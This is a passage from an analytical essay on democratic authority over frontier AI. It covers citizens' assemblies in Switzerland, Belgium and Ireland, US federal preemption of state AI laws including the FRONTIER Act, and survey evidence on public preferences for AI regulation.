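According to the non-domination argument, unchecked power is objectionable even when nobody misuses it. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, take the argument from the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated if others "can determine without reciprocation the conditions of their action". The companies that run search engines and social media feeds already shape what millions of people read and whom they meet, and users have little control over the companies in return. Wielinga and Buijsman conclude that people affected by a decision need representatives with real influence over it.

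Wielinga and Buijsman also describe a 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make it seem fairer. Letting the groups discuss and change the result did, even though 80% of them left it as it was. People may therefore value control that they don't use. But as Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge, participants may simply have found that no better division was available. The experiment also involved small groups dividing goods, so its findings may not apply to governing a frontier developer.

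A critic could object that developers do not have unchecked power, since a legislature can regulate them whenever it likes. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that a law settles only what it addresses. A law requiring watermarks on AI-generated text, for example, doesn't mean voters have decided that companies may replace translators with AI. This answer is too broad, because every law leaves most things open, often deliberately. The argument is strongest where a legislature could not realistically act before the damage was done.

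Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, defends democracy on the grounds that it makes better decisions. In *Democratic Reason* (2013) she argues that a large, inclusive group can outperform a small group of experts because its members think about problems in different ways. They catch each other's errors in discussion, and a majority vote then cancels out some of the errors that remain. For numerical estimates, a simple identity shows how diversity helps:

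squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

Suppose there will be ten serious AI incidents next year. Three specialists with the same training each predict 16, so each specialist's prediction and their average are off by 6, a squared error of 36. Three laypeople predict 2, 9 and 22. Their individual squared errors average about 70, nearly twice the specialists', but their average prediction is 11, which has a squared error of only 1. The difference between those two errors is the variance of their predictions, about 69.

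The advantage disappears if the laypeople make the same mistake. If all three read an alarming article and predict 22, the variance is zero and their squared error is 144. Critics of Landemore argue that voters often err in the same direction. Her argument also supports randomly selected assemblies at least as much as elected parliaments, whose members tend to resemble each other. In *Open Democracy* (2020), she proposes giving randomly selected assemblies a central role. For frontier AI, her argument is a reason not to leave decisions to a few companies whose staff have similar training and incentives, although a diverse group cannot correct errors about test results it has never seen.

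### Objections to participation and to majority rule

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. He makes five objections: AI does not need additional legitimacy, existing institutions already govern AI, participation uses up resources in a way that creates injustice, participation is morally short-sighted, and participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt the demand for it.

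According to Wielinga and Buijsman, his point about legitimacy is that AI always operates inside an institution that already has the relevant power. This is convincing for a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool, because health regulators and courts already supervise the hospital. It is much less convincing for a frontier developer, which creates a new power that others put to many uses. Wielinga and Buijsman make a similar reply about social media networks, which could not exist in their present form without their algorithms.

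The objection about resources is harder to answer. Himmelreich observes that the most marginalised people "lack the time, the money, the relevant social capital" to take part effectively, so participation can give more influence to people who already have it. Wielinga and Buijsman suggest paying participants and asking them to help govern AI rather than design it, which takes less work. Payment makes up for lost wages but does not give a newcomer the confidence or contacts of a professional lobbyist.

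Wielinga and Buijsman think it plausible that participation by victims' representatives would help prevent the injustice of discriminatory hiring software, but they allow that there may be better ways to prevent it. An enforceable ban on discrimination could well do more than a panel of representatives.

Himmelreich instead proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. His objections therefore count against participation as a cure-all, but not against laws passed by legislatures or against agencies that have to justify their decisions. The objections fit well with a definition of democratic regulation that requires authorisation and accountability but not participation.

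A broader objection is that voters know too little about AI to govern it. Few can tell whether a laboratory has properly tested whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, and since a single vote almost never decides an election, few have much reason to learn. Politicians who follow such voters may adopt rules that make people feel safe but achieve little.

*The urban right to AI* (2026), which is about AI in cities, proposes that residents have power over objectives, constraints and acceptable risks, while experts work within those limits. An engineer can estimate how much a safety test reduces the chance of an accident, but engineering can't determine how much delay to medical research that reduction is worth. The two questions are not always easy to separate, because experts usually draw up the options, and someone who can choose between only two has less power than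 it seems.

Evidence on how beginners approach AI legislation is limited. In *AI-Voyager*, Gaikwad, Dixit and colleagues (2026) gave 24 people two unfamiliar AI bills and an AI system to help explore them. When asked what they would change, participants mostly wanted to know what a bill covered, how its licensing and data retention would work, and who would enforce it. Legislators should ask the same questions. But participants rarely checked the sources behind the system's answers, so laypeople's judgement can depend heavily on whoever summarises the evidence for them.

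Majorities may also neglect people who cannot vote. Today's voters would enjoy most of the early benefits of faster AI development, but some of the risks fall on foreigners and people not yet born. The affectedness argument implies that those people should have a say too, which makes the problem worse for democracies.

Future people and foreigners cannot vote, which justifies limits on majority rule but not leaving the decisions to developers. Companies represent them no better than elected governments do, since a company's customers and shareholders are also alive today and mostly live in rich countries. Constitutional rights, treaties and independent bodies can limit what a majority does to outsiders. Wales, for example, has had a commissioner for future generations since 2016, although the commissioner can only advise public bodies and review their work.

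Elected governments can also misuse AI. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025) describes two ways AGI could end a free society: a "despotic Leviathan", in which the state uses it for surveillance and control, and an "absent Leviathan", in which the state loses its legitimacy. Strict regulation could contribute to the first outcome, even under an elected government. For example, a government that licenses models could require developers to help with surveillance in exchange for approval.

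Stronger regulatory powers therefore need stronger accountability, such as published reasons for decisions, appeals to independent courts and a separation between the licensing authority and the security services. A duty to publish test results gives officials much less leverage over developers than a licence does. Lazar and Pascal also worry about a gentler loss of democracy, in which governments hand more and more decisions to AGI because it performs better than people. Elected officials might authorise every step and still reach a point where nobody could realistically take the power back.

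### Careful companies and company-run panels

A laboratory's lack of democratic authorisation matters even if it is more careful than any law would require, because its caution depends on the goodwill of its managers, who can change their minds or lose their jobs. Anthropic, for instance, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that private power over people's lives needs legitimacy too, but that the right way to provide it depends on the kind of power and how burdensome the procedure is. For a careful laboratory, a court or regulator with the power to overrule it would be enough, without elections.

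Some developers have asked the public for help with their decisions. In 2023 OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways of consulting the public, but OpenAI announced in advance that the experiments would not bind it, at least for the time being. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) draws on interviews with some of the teams and identifies several unspoken assumptions, including that participation should work at a large scale, concern a single model and produce abstract principles on which people agree. These assumptions exclude important questions. For example, a panel that discusses how a chatbot should answer political questions can't decide whether the company should train a more powerful model.

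In the same year, Anthropic ran a similar experiment called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and the researchers used the result to train a research model separate from the one Anthropic sold. Anthropic decided how much influence the public's principles would have on its commercial models, and later added one of them, on disability rights, to the guidelines for Claude 3.

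In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) regard Anthropic's experiment and Meta's Community Forums as promising first steps and offer a scale for measuring further progress. Lazar and Pascal are more sceptical, because a company that accepts "inputs" still controls the agenda and decides where inputs are welcome. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) similarly finds that participatory AI governance has become very good at recording what communities want, but that these records do not constrain the institutions that ask for them.

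One test is whether a panel can make its sponsor do something the sponsor would rather not do. OpenAI's programme fails because its results were not binding, and Anthropic's fails because the company chose what to adopt. A developer could pass by committing in advance to let a panel make a decision and having an outsider enforce it. Seger and colleagues think companies could delegate decisions to representative panels in this way. This would limit the company's power, but nobody would have authorised the company to choose which questions the public may decide. *Power to the People?* (2022) rightly warns that participation run by private actors "cannot stand in for democratic politics".

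### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, people selected by lot learn about an issue and make recommendations. Seger and colleagues prefer such assemblies to open consultations, where participants select themselves and so have only a weak claim to speak for everyone else.

In November 2025 EPFL, the Swiss federal technology institute in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly for French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes its design. The organisers wrote to 7,000 random addresses from the Federal Statistical Office. Of the 734 people who answered a questionnaire, 177 were willing to attend for four days. The organisers drew 40 of these volunteers by lottery, weighting each person's chance of selection to bring the group closer to the population in age, sex, education and politics.

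The weighting corrected some of the bias among the volunteers. University graduates made up 44.0% of respondents and 49.2% of volunteers, but only 37.5% of the assembly. It was less successful with people on the political right, who made up 11.2% of respondents, 6.8% of volunteers and 8.1% of the assembly. A lottery also can't correct for differences that the organisers didn't measure. Only one in 40 of the people they wrote to was willing to come, and those who were willing were probably more interested in AI or politics than those who weren't.

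After spending the first day learning about AI, participants agreed on priorities and wrote 20 proposals. They asked for a federal AI office, long-term research funding, public education, help for workers changing careers, labels for human-made work, stronger copyright, ethical legislation and action against cybercrime. They also wanted limits on autonomous decision-making by AI systems. Most of these proposals concern how Switzerland should live with AI rather than how companies abroad should train it. The universities had organised the assembly on their own initiative, so the authorities had no obligation to respond.

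Belgium's 2024 citizens' panel had closer ties to government. The foreign ministry organised it as part of the country's presidency of the Council of the European Union and, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit*, sent 16,200 invitations. Sixty citizens met over three weekends and produced nine messages, which Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* describes as a general direction rather than specific measures. Press Club Brussels reported a gap between the citizens' concerns, notably the environment and deepfakes, and the EU's AI Act.

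The panel came too late to close that gap. It presented its conclusions on May 25, 2024, four days after EU governments gave the Act final approval. "Now it is up to us to continue the work," Prime Minister Alexander De Croo told the participants, according to the Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Citizen's panel on AI issues*. He announced his resignation two weeks later, after losing an election. The Swiss assembly was more independent of government and the Belgian panel had better access to it, but neither was guaranteed to affect legislation.

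Ireland has shown how an assembly can have more influence. In 2017 a citizens' assembly recommended liberalising the country's abortion law, a parliamentary committee examined its proposals, and voters approved the constitutional change in a 2018 referendum. The assembly let informed citizens take part in the decision, while parliament and the electorate authorised it. An Irish parliamentary committee has now recommended an assembly on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That assembly would be more likely to influence policy if the government committed beforehand to answering each recommendation and the assembly met before the relevant laws were final.

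### Referendums and laws with effects abroad

If voters reject a frontier AI safety rule that nearly all specialists recommend, the result is democratic under this definition even if it is a mistake. The vote has authority and responds to public opinion, and this is enough as long as the decision remains open to challenge and reversal. In 1955, for example, 83% of Swedish voters rejected a switch to driving on the right, although the neighbouring countries already drove on that side and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. The referendum was advisory, and parliament approved the switch in 1963. Parliament had the authority to do so, and voters could vote its members out at the next election. The chance to reverse a decision is a weaker safeguard for AI if a mistake leads to disaster before anyone can correct it, which is a good reason to let regulators act quickly in an emergency,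 subject to later review by parliament or a court.

A law can affect people abroad who have no vote on it. If a developer changes its model everywhere to comply with the EU's AI Act, because a single version is cheaper to maintain, a user in Kenya gets a product shaped by a parliament she didn't elect. Europeans can authorise the Act and hold its makers accountable through elections, but she cannot. Without the Act, however, the developer would have made the choice, and she did not elect its board either.

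Governments have a stronger claim to set security standards that end up applying worldwide than to set worldwide standards for speech. A requirement to stop AI agents from breaking into other people's computers protects a Kenyan hospital as well as a German one, and few people in either country would object to it. But a rule about which political or religious statements a chatbot may make would impose one society's values on another.

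## Which government should make the rules

The Kenyan user's problem also exists inside the United States. If a developer changes how it tests its models to comply with SB 53, a user in Texas gets a product that California's legislature helped shape, and she can't vote in California. Unlike the Kenyan, she helps elect Congress, which can overrule California. Whether it should has been one of the main American disputes about AI law since 2025.

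### Floors and ceilings

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can also displace state laws that don't conflict with its own. Lawyers call this preemption. Suppose a state requires developers to report dangerous incidents within 3 days, and Congress then passes a law that gives them 15. If the federal law is a ceiling, only the 15-day deadline applies. If it is a floor, both apply, so developers must still report to the state within 3 days. In either case, the federal deadline would override a state deadline of 30 days.

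When Congress doesn't say which it intends, courts look for a conflict between the two laws. A developer in the example can obey both by reporting within 3 days, so the state's duty would probably survive unless a court found that it obstructed the federal law's purpose.

### From an executive order to a bill

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republican lawmakers revived the idea in November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). On December 11, President Trump acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it, he complained that state laws create a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", force ideological bias into models and sometimes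 regulate beyond state borders. The order directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so these measures were a way to pressure the states. They did not stop the states, and six months later ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

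In its National Policy Framework of March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" (Law360, *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*, 2026). The order could not preempt those laws. The four-page framework relied on existing agencies for oversight, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). It was only a recommendation, as Crossan, Franco and Serafino explain in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

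On June 4, Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released the first detailed bargain, a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have imposed federal transparency, incident-reporting and audit duties on frontier developers. In return, it would have blocked for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this would turn a minimum standard into a maximum, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

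In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock thought the freeze would reach well beyond frontier safety, because the draft's definition of "development" included choosing a model's training objectives, fine-tuning it and deciding whether it was safe to release. Courts tend to apply such clauses according to a state law's effect. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law already governed. A state law on children's chatbots might be struck down for the same reason if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. Bullock was almost certain that the freeze would void a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, although the draft had no child safety rules to replace it. He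 called the draft the best federal framework yet but still judged it "net-negative". He would have accepted a version that displaced only the three state frontier laws and replaced them with federal equivalents.

On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, proposed a different route. It would treat a company as deceptive if the company secretly steered its model's answers towards objectives that users didn't expect (Arnold & Porter, *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). In its announcement, the FTC (2026) argued that a law like Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state laws (summarised in EPIC, 2026). Colorado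 had already replaced its law in May, before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Even if the FTC's theory succeeds in court, it would barely affect the frontier laws, because a duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident doesn't change what a model tells its users.

### Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on July 23. Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting, or disclosure about catastrophic risks. States could still apply general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect children, and set conditions for their own purchases. Unlike the June freeze, section 9(b) has no end date.

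The word "new" is ambiguous, and a state could argue that it exempts existing laws. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, and a ban on enforcement makes little sense if it applies only to future laws. A court would probably treat the clause as a ceiling on state regulation.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would shield more companies from state rules than it would regulate. Its federal duties apply to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, but section 9(b) protects any company that builds or owns an AI model. A state therefore couldn't require a smaller developer to report a catastrophic incident, and the federal law wouldn't require it either. The gap could also grow, because the bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower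 them. If efficiency gains make it possible to train dangerous models with less computation, the department would need to lower the thresholds to cover them.

Section 9(b) might also let states forbid an activity while barring them from requiring information about it. California could not require an independent test of a model, but none of the three areas clearly covers a direct limit on what developers may build, such as the state's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement. Developers would certainly contest this reading, because the clause that preserves state rules on AI use applies only to rules that put no substantive obligations on model development.

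On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a rewrite that would turn the federal ceiling into a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues relay that the rewrite would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

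If federal law sets a minimum that states may exceed, someone must decide which state laws are "more protective." Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises this problem. If a state demands reports within 3 days but only about deaths, and the federal law allows 15 days but covers every serious break-in, neither law is stricter overall. Comparing the laws duty by duty would solve this, since a developer would report deaths within 3 days and other incidents within 15. If a judge had to compare whole laws instead, each new state law could lead to years of litigation.

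Trump could also veto the rewrite, since he wants a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the incoming Democratic majorities are too small to override him. At a December 1 panel in Washington, neither a state legislator nor a privacy advocate expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

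### How the White House opposed a bill in Utah

The legislator on that panel was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who had already faced federal opposition even though there was no federal law. His HB 286 used the same thresholds as SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days, and it would have let whistleblowers sue over retaliation. It would also have required a child protection plan from developers of popular chatbots that children might use. A committee of the Utah House approved the bill without dissent.

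On February 12, 2026, a White House office wrote to the majority leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, an AI bill, and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026); its sponsor, Fiefia, says he withdrew it. The letter had no legal force and may not have been decisive, since bills die in second chambers for many reasons. Still, the administration offered no changes that would have made the bill acceptable, even though part of it dealt with child safety, which Trump's own order had exempted from the preemption he would ask Congress for.

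Utah made its own decision in the sense that its senators were free to ignore the letter and voters can hold them responsible for what they did. But if the letter did stop the bill, the administration achieved the effect of a ceiling in one state without a vote in Congress, a published standard or anything a court could review. Informal pressure is less accountable than a statute, but also easier to reverse. In June Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back next session. His victory suggests that a Republican can defy the White House on AI and keep his voters' support, though it doesn't show that they wanted HB 286, because voters weigh many issues in a primary.

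### The democratic case for each level

The best argument for national rules is that the whole country has a say in them. When a California law changes a product nationwide, people in the other 49 states live with a decision they had no say in. Congress represents people unequally, since Wyoming has as many senators as California, but voters in every state at least elect some of its members.

Bullock also argues that a federal regulator could fill gaps in state laws. Illinois will require audits, but developers will choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to compete by being lenient. The Illinois law also gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules. A federal regulator could license auditors, police conflicts of interest and set minimum standards. It could also deal with companies that technically comply with SB 53 while disclosing very little, as Bullock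 thinks xAI does. It might not use these powers, and Bullock concedes that the current commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been sceptical about AI safety.

Fiefia defends state laws as products of "laboratories of democracy". The idea goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". That condition doesn't hold for frontier AI, because a strict state can change products everywhere and a lax one can expose its neighbours to a dangerous model. Three nearly identical laws that apply to the same few companies also make a poor experiment, because without a comparison group no one can tell whether they prevent accidents.

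States can still show that a law is workable, and Congress has drawn on state law. Bullock finds that parts of the June draft copied SB 53 almost word for word. The claim that states are closer to voters is most convincing for local uses of AI, such as in schools or policing, where state legislators can see the effects and hear from the people affected. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. His own bill covered such risks, which is consistent if he sees state law as a stopgap until Congress acts.

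The same reasoning about borders supports international rules, which could cover AI agents that attack computers abroad and keep a rival from undoing the benefit of one country's delay. Their democratic weakness is that voters authorise them only indirectly, by electing a government that negotiates with others, and cannot vote out the other governments. Treaties are also slow to change and hard to enforce. North Korea, for example, withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons.

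The European Union avoids part of this weakness because its elected parliament and its member governments both approved the AI Act. The Act largely prevents member states from adding their own restrictions on the AI systems it covers, but it imposes stricter duties than any American state does, which shows that uniform rules can be strong. Most American opponents of preemption object to what Congress has offered in exchange, rather than to uniform rules themselves.

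No comparable elected body exists for the whole world. The June draft only directed federal agencies to form "alliances or coalitions" with friendly governments on research and technical standards. An agreement to share incident reports would suit such a coalition, because each member would benefit from the warnings even if some rivals stayed out. A long pause in development, however, would require those rivals to join.

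### What one rulebook would save

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, not money that companies now spend on compliance. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity, and no independent estimate supports it.

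A rough calculation shows how much those assumptions have to deliver. Federal taxes take about 17% of national output, so another $561 billion in revenue requires

561 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 3,300,

or about $3.3 trillion of additional output. That is nearly 1% of everything the United States is likely to produce over the period. State laws could conceivably cost that much if they kept many ordinary businesses from using AI. But the estimate concerns state AI laws in general, while the FRONTIER Act would displace only rules about catastrophic risk. It is therefore no guide to what that bill would save.

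Complying with the three states' frontier laws looks inexpensive because, so far, their duties rarely conflict. A large developer can satisfy all three by writing one thorough framework, hiring an auditor for Illinois and reporting incidents within 72 hours, or 24 where California requires it. The heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue, so they should not fall on most of the start-ups whose burden Trump's order stressed.

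CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a better example of a harmful patchwork at the December panel. Some states require online services to verify users' ages, while privacy rules restrict the information they could use to do so, so a company may be unable to obey both. This conflict supports a national rule on age verification, and a similar one could arise if states began to set technical safety standards for frontier models. If one state required a test that another prohibited, there would be a strong case for a ceiling on testing methods.

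### A freeze without a federal standard

Supporters of preemption usually present it as a question of who should regulate. Whether that is accurate depends on what would replace the state laws. The ten-year freeze of 2025 would have replaced them, in Bullock's words, with "essentially nothing". The June draft included federal duties to replace the state frontier laws, but none to replace the child safety rules that the freeze might have voided. The July bill's federal duties match the state laws it would displace much more closely, except for developers below its threshold.

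A freeze with no replacement would leave developers subject to general law, including liability for harm. That is roughly what Dickinson recommends, and Congress has the authority to choose it. Members would vote openly, and voters could remove them. But Congress would be deciding that frontier developers should have no special duties. A preference for a single set of rules can't justify that decision, so supporters of the freeze need to answer the argument from harm to third parties.

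State laws give companies a reason to accept federal duties in exchange for uniform rules. Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 freeze, agreed to substantial duties as part of such a bargain. Some supporters might reply that a freeze only holds things steady while Congress writes a proper law, but it would already give the industry most of what it wanted, leaving companies with less reason to accept federal duties. An expiry date would restore some of the pressure, but Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI."

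A freeze wouldn't necessarily stop the federal government from intervening, either. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Bullock notes that officials relied on powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process.

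The FRONTIER Act would replace such improvisation with a defined emergency power. A provisional order to suspend work on a model would expire within 45 days, and a final order would expire after 90 days unless the commerce secretary made a new finding of imminent risk. The company could demand a hearing and challenge a final order in court, and Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. If Congress instead froze state laws and passed nothing else, federal officials could still stop a model as they stopped Fable 5, without any of these limits.

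## What the public wants and how far opinion is a mandate

Legislators in any government that regulates AI will want to know whether voters support the rules. Large majorities tell pollsters that AI needs regulation, but how much authority this gives legislators depends on what the polls measured.

An opinion is the answer someone gives when asked about an issue, and salience is how much that issue matters to them. Measuring opinion takes a representative sample and a question that doesn't push people towards one answer. But a voter may favour strict AI rules and still choose a candidate entirely on the price of petrol, so evidence of salience has to come from questions that make people weigh issues against each other, or from actions that require some sacrifice.

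A considered judgement is an opinion that people keep after learning more, hearing the other side and weighing the downsides. Researchers can look for one by questioning people before and after they study the subject, or by checking whether well-informed people give the same answer as everyone else. A mandate is voters' permission for a particular policy. The best evidence of a mandate is a vote on the policy itself. A general election is weaker evidence because the winners campaigned on many issues, and it is almost no evidence of a mandate for a policy that few voters had heard of.

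### Choosing between two proposals

Survey respondents who answer one question at a time can favour safety, innovation and low prices without having to choose among them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, avoided this problem with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of features. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults online, with at least 2,000 in each of Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

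Each respondent saw nine pairs of invented proposals and picked one from each pair. The proposals had three features, varied at random: their purpose (to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"), who would write the rules (government authorities or technology firms), and whether the rules would apply nationally or internationally. One pair might contain a national safety rule written by firms and an international innovation rule written by governments. Someone who cares most about safety will pick the first, even if she would rather not have firms write it. Averaging over many thousands of such choices isolates the effect of each feature.

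Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12.5 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They favored government over firms by only 2.9 points, and international over national rules by the same margin.

These figures understate how people chose when a feature was really at stake. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose couldn't decide the matter. In the other 57%, the gap was

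12.5 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 22 points,

which means that people took the safety proposal about 61% of the time and the innovation proposal about 39%. The same calculation for who writes the rules gives governments roughly 52.5% and firms 47.5%. On average, then, people had a clear priority about the purpose of regulation and only a slight one about its author.

The effects differ widely between countries, which the averages do not show. An asterisk marks an effect that Lundgren and Tallberg could not distinguish from zero, and a minus sign means respondents leaned the other way.

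| Country | Safety over innovation (points) | Government over firms (points) | International over national (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

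In China and India the preference for safety just misses statistical significance, though it is significant without the weights that correct for groups missing from the sample. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by firms, and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that growth matters more to people in poorer countries with large AI sectors, and that people turn to companies where the state seems less able to govern a complex technology. Both explanations are plausible, but seven countries are too few to test them. The Chinese enthusiasm for government authority is also hard to interpret, since people in an autocracy may be wary of telling a pollster they want less of it.

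The experiment asked about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, but not about training or releasing frontier models. The preference for safety would probably carry over, because it barely changed between the three subjects (12.1, 11.8 and 13.7 points). The preference for government is less certain to carry over, because it was 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare but indistinguishable from zero for the workplace. A frontier developer is a private business, like the employers in the workplace questions, and a possible source of security threats, like the armies in the warfare questions, so it is unclear which way people would lean.

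Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which they describe as putting innovation first and leaving much to the market, is the least in line with public preferences, including those of Americans. They have good evidence for this on the purpose of regulation. Americans do prefer that government write the rules, but only slightly.

### What people mean by "regulation"

Before the experiment, the same survey asked to what extent people "agree or disagree that AI requires regulation". Americans averaged 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7, between "somewhat agree" and "agree". The question doesn't specify who would do the regulating, so this result doesn't by itself show support for legislation, though a campaigner could easily present it that way. When the same Americans had to choose, they preferred government rules to company rules by only about 52.5% to 47.5%. Many people who agree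 that AI "requires regulation" evidently don't mind much whether the rules come from a legislature or a company.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 that covered slowing AI development and banning advanced systems, both more demanding measures than regulation in general. Support for regulation was broad. People who trusted the government or saw greater risks were more likely to support both slowdowns and bans, while those who trusted AI companies were less likely to support restrictions. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, by contrast, trust in government made no clear difference to whether people thought AI required regulation. The surveys differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but one likely reason for the different results is that people with very different politics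 can all support "regulation" when the question doesn't specify what it would involve.

In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64% wanted no superhuman AI until developers had proved it safe and controllable, or wanted none ever. The institute's position is a reason to look closely at the survey's wording, but not to dismiss the result. The 64% can't show majority support for a permanent ban, because it includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it had passed a test, which amounts to licensing.

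### How much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms

Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll for the November 2026 congressional elections called AI and data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote, and another 33% called them a "major" one. Advocates of regulation often cite the combined figure of 56%.

The question covers both AI and data centres, according to Crowell & Moring and Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, although Nazzaro and Frazin describe the answers as being about data centres. Someone angry about a building site, someone afraid of superintelligence and a construction worker who wanted more data centres would all have said "crucial". Other answers suggest that voters who wanted more data centres were a minority. In the same poll, 76% opposed a new data centre in their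 community, and two-thirds said that AI would do society more harm than good (NDTV Profit, 2026).

Voters could also name as many major factors as they liked. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but corruption and the cost of living were each a major factor for about nine in ten. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, most named the economy or the state of democracy as the top issue facing the country, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). About four in ten also said they were voting to express opposition to President Trump.

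AI therefore mattered to many voters but was the main issue for few. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, told Nazzaro and Frazin that calling it an AI or data-centre election was "wish-casting". He has an interest in that reading, as campaigners do in the opposite one, but the AP poll supports him on the ranking of issues.

There is some evidence that the issue moved votes. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) draws on an August poll of 1,000 American adults by the survey researchers who wrote it. Among opponents of data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. An association between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. That doesn't establish which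 came first, since people who had already chosen a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centres.

### What voters decided about data centres

Local voters also decided directly on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Counts of the measures range from 41 to 47, partly because some results came in late, but in every count restrictions won nearly all the votes. Nazzaro and Frazin count 40 victories for restrictions out of 41. The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, which rejected a mild amendment requiring public hearings before the local government approved large industrial projects.

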